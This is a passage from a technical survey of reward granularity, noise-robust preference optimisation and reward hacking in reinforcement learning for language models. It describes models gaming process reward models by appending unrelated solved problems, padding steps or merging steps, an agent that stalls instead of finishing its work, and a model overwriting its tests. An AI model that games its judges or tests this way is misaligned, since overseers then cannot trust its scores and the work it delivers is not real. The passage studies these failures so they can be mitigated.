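$$w_t\propto\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that controls how strongly the weights vary, $\eta$ is the probability that the pair has the wrong label, and $\|\nabla\delta_t\|$ is the size of the gradient at position $t$. A position gets less weight if the label is doubtful and the position would change the model a lot. But $\eta$ is unknown, and computing a separate gradient for every token takes a lot of compute.

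PORT therefore uses a substitute. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a training batch on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tokens at position $t$ have rank $F_w$ in the preferred answer and $F_l$ in the rejected one, the weight is

$$w_t=1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_l-F_w)\big)$$

One diagram in the paper shows a plus sign where the derivation requires a minus sign. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it explains about a fifth of the variation in that quantity.

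In the seasons example, suppose the model shares the common misconception, so that "closest" has a rank of 0.7 and "farthest" 0.5. If the judge correctly prefers "farthest", that position gets a weight of 1.41. If the judge mistakenly prefers "closest", the weight is 1.59, so the wrong label counts for more than the right one. The rank difference shows whether the model and the judge disagree, which is evidence against the judge only where the model is more likely to be right. The difference is also hard to interpret when the two answers are worded differently, because the 40th token of one then has no particular relation to the 40th token of the other.

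Zhu and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in a dataset about harmless answers. The table gives the share of answers a classifier rated safe on 100 test prompts, then the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4. SamS chooses which pairs to train on. β-DPO and Dr. DPO adjust the training without distinguishing between tokens.

| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
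|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45%, 59.3% | 42%, 56.8% | 38%, 53.4% |
| SamS | 53%, 65.9% | 53%, 65.8% | 46%, 60.1% |
| β-DPO | 54%, 66.7% | 51%, 64.3% | 47%, 60.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 52%, 65.1% | 50%, 63.5% | 48%, 61.8% |
| PORT | 56%, 68.5% | 55%, 67.6% | 53%, 65.9% |

PORT's win rate is higher than its best rival's by 1.8 points at the two lower noise rates, 4.1 at the highest, and 4.0 when the wrong labels fall mainly on close pairs. However, each safety figure is based on 100 prompts and has a sampling error of about 5 points, as large as PORT's biggest lead in safety. The classifier can also rate an answer safe because it is irrelevant. In the paper's example, PORT's model answers a question about harming a relative with a rambling account of Mother's Day.

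In a separate test on general instructions, with 30% of labels flipped and three seeds, PORT beat SamS 67.6% to 64.8% with LLaMA2-7B. The two were about level with Qwen3-4B, at 53.6% and 53.8%.

PORT starts from one preference label per pair and changes how strongly that label affects each token position. It doesn't collect or infer a separate reward for each token, so the widening lead only appears to contradict the idea that noisier feedback calls for coarser credit.

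The comparison also does not show whether the token weights cause the gain. Rank differences lie between −1 and 1, so PORT's weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, while ordinary DPO uses 1 everywhere. Multiplying every weight by 1.5 is equivalent to raising DPO's coefficient $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15. In the search for good settings, the overall scale mattered more than the variation between tokens. Raising the scale from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the validation score from 0.09 to 0.31, while at a scale of 1.5 all three strengths of token variation scored between 0.26 and 0.31. Two more runs would answer the question, one with a constant weight of 1.5 and one that gives every token the average weight of its pair.

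The theory's guarantee of improvement also depends on timing. If every label is equally likely to be wrong and the error rate is below 50%, the condition for that guarantee fails near the start of training and holds only once the model separates most correctly labelled pairs by a clear margin.

*Se-DPO* combines the size of a token's estimated reward with the entropy of the reference model's prediction. Size alone isn't enough because a large estimate may be mostly error. If the errors are independent, the total noise for a fixed amount of signal is lowest when each token's weight is proportional to its true reward divided by the variance of its error. Doubling the standard deviation of a token's error therefore cuts its weight to a quarter. Updating the weights during training worked much better than fixing them in advance.

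### A graded score inside a binary verdict

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) combine two signals that both cover the whole answer but differ in the number of values they can take. A program marks the final answer to a mathematics problem right or wrong, and a reward model gives a continuous score. On 250 hard-to-check problems, the program they chose accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. At its most lenient threshold, the reward model rejected 8% of the right answers but accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

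The HERO method uses the reward model only to rank answers that received the same verdict from the program. It rescales the scores of rejected answers to a narrow band around 0 and those of accepted answers to a band around 1. With a half-width of 0.05, the highest-scoring rejected answer gets 0.05 and the lowest-scoring accepted one gets 0.95, so the reward model can't overturn the program's verdict.

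HERO then weights each prompt by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the sampled answers, compared with its running average $\bar\sigma$:

$$w=0.5+\frac{1.5}{1+e^{-5(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}$$

A prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. A spread 0.2 above average raises the weight to 1.60, and a spread 0.2 below average lowers it to 0.90. The weight restores information about the spread that the rescaling removes. For example, the rescaling puts three wrong answers with scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in the same places within the band as three with scores of 1, 3 and 5.

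As written, the weight multiplies every reward for a prompt, so it would cancel if GRPO then divided by the group's standard deviation. The weight has an effect only if GRPO applies it after that division or skips the division. When the program rejects every answer, the same division would also undo the narrow band by scaling the small remaining differences up to full size.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems that are easy to check. HardVerify-Math contains 250 problems whose answers are hard to check.

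| Reward | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Program only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO with prompt weights | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain comes from combining the two signals. The prompt weights add 1.2 and 3.8 points, but each result has a sampling error of about 3 points. The best half-width for the band was 0.05 when the program could check the answers, and 0.1 or 0.2 when it often could not.

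A wide spread of scores, like high variance in token rewards, can come from real differences in quality or from errors. HERO gives the prompt more weight in training in either case.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain why some spread is nevertheless necessary. Algorithms like GRPO learn only from differences within a group. If $O$ is the outcome reward and a finer signal $\Phi$ has the weight $\beta$, the variance in a group is

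$$\text{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, so the policy can learn only from $\Phi$. A reward for partial progress is then useless if no attempt makes any progress. Li and Shi's condition can therefore rule out a finer signal, but it can't show that one is useful, because random errors also create variance.

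### Experiments that vary noise and level

An ideal experiment would combine several noise rates with several reward levels and keep everything else the same. In control tasks, Knox and colleagues' simulations come closest. They used two kinds of label at seven clip lengths, but random errors became rarer as clips got longer. *LEMUR* (2026) varied only clip length. With 300 comparisons from each simulated teacher, the policy learned more from clips of 50 and 35 steps than from single steps.

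*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) analyses why both very short and very long clips can fail. It assumes a judge adds up the rewards in a clip and then guesses how well things will go afterwards. With a discount of 0.99, an error in that guess counts at 91% of its size after 10 steps and 37% after 100, so judgements of short clips depend more on the guess.

Long clips cause a problem in the update because SP3O reuses comparisons of old behaviour by multiplying the probability ratios of all the actions in a clip. If every action has become 5% more likely, the product is 1.6 for 10 steps and 131 for 100. In a small experiment, clips that were too short or too long could lower performance, but the best length depends on how wrong the judge's guesses are and how fast the policy changes.

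Guo and Emadi's framework both predict that step labels retain a share $(1-2\eta)^2$ of their signal at a flip rate of $\eta$. The measured advantage of step over outcome supervision was 4.8-fold, which lies between the predictions with and without noise. By this formula, a 4.8-fold advantage with clean labels would vanish at a flip rate of about 27%, provided the outcome labels stayed correct.

Lou and colleagues compared the two levels in an artificial task with known good and bad actions. Crediting each step with its own reward always beat giving every step the result of the whole sequence. The gap grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups. Smaller groups make the comparison between sequences noisier, so the experiment varied the noise in the sequence-level signal, while the step rewards stayed exact throughout.

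Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the unit in which errors occur. A model wrote a group of programs for each task, and each program's reward was the share of three tests it passed. The researchers corrupted 10% of the results in four ways. The table shows the best validation score, measured without noise.

| Results that flip together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
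|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for every program in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for every program in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single test of a single program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by a whole group did less harm than errors that differed between programs, though most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. Flipping every result in a group reverses all its advantages, so when 10% of groups are flipped, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size.

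Independent errors can create differences where none exist. If eight programs are all correct, GRPO rightly learns nothing from them. But if each verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped, at least one program will be marked as a failure 57% of the time. If only one is, it gets an advantage of −2.65. Finer rewards can make this problem worse, because judging each part separately gives errors more chances to differ between answers.

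In this study, Qwen3-8B stayed within about 1 point of its clean score with up to 20% of groups flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe noise rate for outcome rewards in mathematics, where even 20% to 30% noise measurably lowered accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a task, so the errors averaged out over training, whereas an error in the training data recurs every time.

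Noise can also interact with response length. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that slightly perturbing response-level advantages made training unstable, and attributes this to an advantage estimate that ignores the length of the responses.

### What each signal measures

An adaptive method needs to know where the fine estimate is wrong, but most of the available signals measure something else:

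| Signal | What it measures | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between judges | Random errors and differences in taste | Misconceptions that the judges share |
| Variance across several reward models | How far the training data leaves the score undecided | Errors in the labels that all the models learned from |
| Spread of scores across answers | Differences in quality plus errors in the scores | Which of the two caused the spread |
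| Surprise or entropy | The policy's uncertainty about what to do or write | Any error in the feedback |
| PORT's rank difference | Disagreement between the policy and the label | Which of them is wrong |
| Accuracy on held-out answers | Errors in the feedback itself | Changes in accuracy as the policy changes |

Preference-based robotics has long used the second signal to choose which comparisons a teacher labels. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), several reward models predict which of two clips the teacher would prefer, and the teacher labels the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A developer could use the same variance to decide where to fall back on coarser rewards, but its value may be limited. In *LEMUR*, choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty helped consistently but mattered much less than the length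 of the clips.

The most direct way to measure feedback noise is to check the reward model on held-out data. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does this to estimate the model's error rates, then corrects the policy update for them. A developer could measure these rates separately for whole answers and for steps, and use them to set one mixture of answer-level and step-level rewards. But average rates don't show which steps the reward model gets wrong, so the developer couldn't use them to adapt the mixture to each step.

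The mixing formula suggests a way to do better. Its denominator equals the average of $(S-E)^2$, which a developer can compute from the two estimates without knowing the truth. For the numerator, a small sample of decisions needs a reference value $Y'$ on the same scale, such as the success rate of separate continuations. The estimated weight is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum (S-E)(Y'-E)}{\sum (S-E)^2}$$

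The reference values don't have to be precise. Their errors cancel over enough decisions if they average to zero and are unrelated to the errors in $E$ and $S$. Computing $\hat\lambda$ separately for surprising and unsurprising responses would show whether the weight should rise with surprise, as it does in GACA. With human preferences, the references would have to come from trusted labels for individual sentences or steps. If the labelers share a misconception with the fine-grained judge, the formula will put too much weight on that judge.

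## Reward hacking with coarse and fine rewards

Training makes high-scoring text more likely, including text that scores well by mistake. If a judge consistently overscores one kind of text, that text can become common in the policy's answers, while random scoring errors mostly average out.

### Why systematic errors grow during training

Suppose a judge approves 10% of a model's false answers to a hard question. It might approve them at random, with an independent chance of error each time. Or it might approve every false answer that quotes a precise-looking figure, and 10% of the model's false answers contain one. A test before training would find the same error rate in both cases.

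The two cases diverge once training starts. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its expected reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]/\beta}$$

Assume that the model starts with 2% correct answers and that the judge always gives those a score of 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point:

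| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Correct answers, random errors | Correct answers, systematic error | False answers with a precise figure, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 8% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 16% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 17% | 83% |

With random errors, stronger optimisation makes the policy nearly perfect. With the systematic error, most answers end up containing a false figure, because such answers are easier to find than correct ones and earn the same reward. The judge's error rate on false answers rises from 10% to nearly 100%, so its accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards.

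In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw both kinds of error in extreme form when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Rewards decided by a coin flip left average accuracy at its starting value of 29.67%. Rewarding each solution for matching the most common answer among 16 at first worked about as well as checking against the correct answer. It collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

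### What each level leaves open to exploitation

A response-level reward reinforces the bad parts of a high-scoring response along with the good ones. If a judge overlooks the mistake about July and approves the seasons answer, GRPO reinforces the false sentence as strongly as the true ones. But the policy has only one verdict per response to exploit, and Yang and colleagues argue that this makes sparse rewards harder to hack.

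A finer reward scores many steps separately, so the policy needs to find only one kind of step that the judge overrates. If the rewards add up, it can repeat that step. A filler sentence that earns 0.05 is harmless once, but forty of them earn 2, more than a correct final answer worth 1. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race. They warn that a model generating text may learn to insert transition words and logical markers that look like careful reasoning.

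The policy also determines how many steps it writes, so a reward that depends on the step count, even indirectly, can change the length of an answer without improving its content.

### Three hacking patterns in ScalePRM

Rahman and colleagues trained a PRM that writes out a check of every step and then gives a verdict $y$ on the whole solution, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. They used it in several reward formulas, with GRPO comparing 16 solutions to each problem. The kind of hacking depended on the formula.

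**Appended solutions.** The simplest reward was the verdict alone:

$$r = y$$

The policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem it could solve. In one example, the task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The model answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the judge gave the response full marks. With this PRM, training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The fix was to give no reward unless the response had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

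**Extra steps.** The second formula adds the share of steps that the judge marks correct, where $k$ of $n$ steps pass:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The policy began to split simple operations into many steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, with separate steps for remarks such as explanations of the notation. Padding raises $k/n$ because it adds good steps without removing the bad ones. With two bad steps, $k/n$ is 0.8 for a ten-step solution and 0.95 for a forty-step one.

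That improvement adds only 0.06 to the reward, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose all 16 solutions fail, with 15 scoring 0.32 and the padded one scoring 0.38. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the padded solution has an advantage of +3.87. A lone correct solution among 15 equal failures would get the same advantage.

Extra steps also appeared with a method called Selective Advantage. It keeps a solution's advantage only at steps whose label agrees with its sign:

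$$A_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \text{ and the step is marked correct} \\ A & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and the step is marked incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so the filter had little effect. The Selective Advantage formula also favours filler. Suppose half the solutions pass with an advantage of +1 and half fail with −1, and a routine step appears equally often in both. Ordinary GRPO gives that step an average advantage of 0. Selective Advantage gives it +0.5, because a step marked correct gets +1 when the solution passes and 0 when it fails.

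**A single step.** The last formula gives each of a solution's $K$ steps a reward of $c_j/K$, where $c_j$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all step rewards in the group, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds up the results from step $k$ to the end:

$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K}\frac{c_j/K-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This sum has a weight of 0.2, and the verdict's advantage has a weight of 0.8. The policy learned to put the whole solution inside one pair of step markers. Dividing by $K$ makes ten correct steps worth 0.1 each, which is the same total as one correct step worth 1, but subtracting the mean favors the single step. If a group contains only those two solutions, the mean over the 11 steps is 0.18, so each of the ten steps is below average. The first of them gets an advantage of −3.16 and the single long step gets +3.16, although both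 solutions are entirely correct.

The paper mentions penalties related to the number of steps as a safeguard against both padding and single-step solutions, but gives no formula. In the final comparison on three benchmarks, Selective Advantage averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict with format checks and 41.2% for the formula that had led to single-step solutions. The formula that used the share of correct steps did worst. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

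### Adding up steps when all of them must be right

In mathematics and many agent tasks, one wrong step can spoil the result. Emadi compares two objectives for a process of $H$ steps, each correct with independent probability $p$:

$$J_{\text{add}} = Hp \qquad\qquad J_{\text{mult}} = p^H$$

The first is the expected number of correct steps, and the second is the chance that all of them are correct. In the earlier example of 100 steps at 99% accuracy, the first is 99 and the second is 0.37.

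Greater accuracy raises both numbers, so in this simple model, improving accuracy serves both objectives. They conflict when a policy can vary its pattern of errors or the length of its solutions. A policy that always makes one mistake in 100 steps averages 99 correct steps but never produces a valid solution. A policy that is perfect half the time and makes four mistakes otherwise averages only 98 correct steps, but half its solutions are valid. Similarly, at 99% accuracy, a 50-step solution is fully correct 61% of the time, but the 100-step version has a higher expected sum of step rewards.

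Rewarding only fully correct chains would remove the conflict but make learning slow at first. The gradient of this all-correct objective, $J_{\text{mult}}$, is $p^{H-1}$ times that of the sum, $J_{\text{add}}$, or 0.006 times for 100 steps at 95% accuracy. Emadi therefore proposes starting with $J_{\text{add}}$ and gradually shifting weight to $J_{\text{mult}}$ as accuracy improves.

*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the lowest step reward. Its method, PURE, changes the return that training assigns to step $t$:

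$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad G_t = \min(r_t,\dots,r_n)$$

The range of possible returns grows with the number of steps when rewards are summed, but it stays the same as the range of a single reward when the return is their minimum. Suppose each true sentence in the seasons answer earns 0.9 and the false one earns −0.5, for a total of 4. Adding ten filler sentences that each earn 0.9 would raise the total to 13 but leave the minimum at −0.5.

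In a training example from the paper, summing the rewards made steps that only discuss how to approach the problem more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely. The PRM had scored the discussion highly, so the model learned to write only discussion instead of solving the problem. Taking the minimum of the rewards lowered the probability of every step in the example, with the largest drop at the first incorrect step.

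Taking the minimum stops rewarding repetition, but it does not correct the judge's errors. An answer consisting entirely of discussion that the judge overrates would still have a high minimum. When the judge's errors are random, the minimum also penalizes answers with more steps. If every step is equally good and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of six scores is too low by 0.13 on average, and the lowest of 100 by 0.25. A policy could reduce this penalty by writing fewer steps. The minimum therefore works best when the judge's step scores contain little random noise.

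### Process rewards in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared trajectory-level, turn-level and token-level training signals in a single setting. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to edit film trailers using tools for viewing frames, analysing sound and checking its work. The researchers trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six others. There were four kinds of task:

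- Content Selection: choose the shots.
- Narrative Sequencing: put the shots in order.
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the result.

The untrained model took 15 to 22 turns on average for each of the first three kinds of task and 87 for Fine Cut.

The outcome reward scored only the finished work. For the first two kinds of task, a program compared the work with the released trailer. The other two also used judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The outcome-only version trained on this score with GRPO.

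For the turn-level versions, another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn as −1, 0 or +1, and Zhao and colleagues averaged three such votes. The advantage at turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

where the process advantage compares the turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. One version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The other reduced it from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30, following a cubic curve that had already brought it down to 0.06 by update 25.

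The token-level versions used no reward and instead trained the model to match the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy that was also given either the reference answer or a suggestion for each turn.

| Training signal | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
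| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Token targets, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
| Token targets, suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

(We calculated the 0.46 from the other scores in its row.)

Training with a fixed process weight produced lower scores than outcome-only training on every kind of task except Fine Cut. Its Content Selection score of 0.482 was almost what a model would get by selecting every available shot. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

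The model had learned to keep gathering evidence instead of finishing:

| Training signal | Turns per attempt | Tool calls | Images viewed | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

The scoring rules may explain this. A turn can earn +1 for finding new information relevant to the task, but routine file operations earn 0, and valid output earns no credit by itself. Suppose seven of eight attempts inspect something useful at turn 30 while the eighth saves its finished edit. The eighth attempt then has a process advantage of −2.47 at that turn, or −1.24 after multiplying by 0.5, which would more than cancel an outcome advantage of +1. The penalty for finishing grows as more of the other attempts keep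 inspecting.

Reducing the weight preserved much of the early benefit. On Fine Cut, the longest kind of task, the final score was 45% higher than with outcome-only training. On the other three kinds of task, the two methods had almost the same average score, at 0.568 and 0.559.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefited because its attempts mix good and bad turns. The process judge labelled 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns positive and 36% negative, compared with 55% and 9% for Content Selection. A single advantage for the whole attempt therefore assigns the wrong credit to more turns in Fine Cut. This explanation fits the results, but it is based on four kinds of task and on labels from the same judge that supplied the process rewards.

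The token-level runs had no reward to hack, so their failures had a different cause. Suggestions for each turn produced gradients about 14 times as large as those from reference answers. The model's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and it viewed no images in 35% of its attempts. These runs also sampled one attempt per task instead of eight, so the comparison changes the amount of data as well as the granularity of the feedback.

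Each method was trained only once. The four repeated evaluations reduce the noise from sampling answers, but they do not show how much a second training run would differ. Zhao and colleagues also chose the interval for reducing $\lambda$ after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. The gap in unfinished attempts, 44.1% against 0.3%, is large enough to be convincing, but the overall difference between 0.447 and 0.413 needs replication.

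### Coarse rewards can be hacked too

The video experiment changed the judge along with the reward level, so it does not prove that turn-level rewards are inherently easier to exploit. The process judge was a different model from the outcome judge and did not see the reference answer. The appended solutions in *ScalePRM* show that a flawed judge of whole answers can fail just as badly.

Some exploits also work equally well with coarse and fine rewards. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared rewarding a model for the share of tests it passed with rewarding it only for passing all of them, in a coding task where the model could overwrite the tests. Hacking took hold slightly later with the denser rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final amount of hacking was almost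 the same.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the total process reward | Good step scores outweighing a wrong answer | GRPO magnifies small differences when all outcomes are equal |
| Charge for each step | Padding with low-value steps | Too high a charge rewards doing almost nothing |
| Use the lowest step reward | Payment for repetition | One mistaken low score decides the total |
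| Gate step credit by the outcome | Credit that contradicts the final verdict | Filler in successful answers still gains |
| Reduce the process weight to zero | Continued optimisation of a flawed step judge | Bad habits may remain, and the timing matters |

**Limits on the process reward** keep right answers ranked above wrong ones. In the *ScalePRM* formula that uses the share of correct steps, a rejected solution earns at most 0.4 and an accepted one at least 0.6. Padding still spread because many comparisons are between solutions with the same verdict. A limit therefore works better if the algorithm does not rescale each group afterwards. Limits on individual token weights, as in S2T, keep a single token from dominating an update but do not stop a policy from adding more tokens.

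**A per-step penalty** has to be larger than the reward for filler and smaller than the reward for useful work. If the judge gives filler 0.3 and useful steps 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 leaves filler with a net reward of −0.2 and useful steps with 0.3. If the judge gives both 0.8, no uniform penalty can separate them.

Penalising unproductive steps can also teach an agent to do nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents on penalties alone, with no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run. They recommend penalising specific bad actions that a program can detect, and rewarding the corresponding good ones. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, such penalties cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt. The success rate was 10% with the penalties and 12% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because both success rates were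 low, it is unclear whether the penalties would affect a more capable agent's success.

**Gating** works when the outcome is more trustworthy than the step labels. A strict gate gives step rewards only to answers that pass the final check, so a failed answer gains nothing from good-looking steps. But it gives no guidance when every answer fails, which is when step rewards would be most useful. Li and Shi describe *VeriGate* as using step supervision when outcome rewards no longer distinguish between answers. This restores a learning signal, but in those groups the outcome can't correct a mistake by the step judge. In the example above, padding earned its inflated advantage in such a group.

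Reducing the process weight during training lets step rewards guide the policy early on and makes the outcome reward the main influence later. In the video experiment, 6.2% of attempts still ran out of budget after 20 updates with no process reward, so some of the learned behaviour remained. Developers can watch for the process reward rising while the outcome reward falls, but by the time this happens, the policy has already begun to exploit the judge. Starting the reduction earlier is safer but provides less guidance on long tasks.

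Phasing out a reward may be unnecessary when a program can verify real progress. Li and Shi rewarded a theorem-proving model for each drop in the number of goals left to prove, as checked by proof software. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in 4.4 training iterations on average with a constant reward, and in 5.3 when they phased the reward out. Final success was about the same, at 100% and 99%. They warn, however, that a policy rewarded for good form, such as reading a file before changing it, can keep optimising that reward after it has mastered the task, and perform worse as a result.
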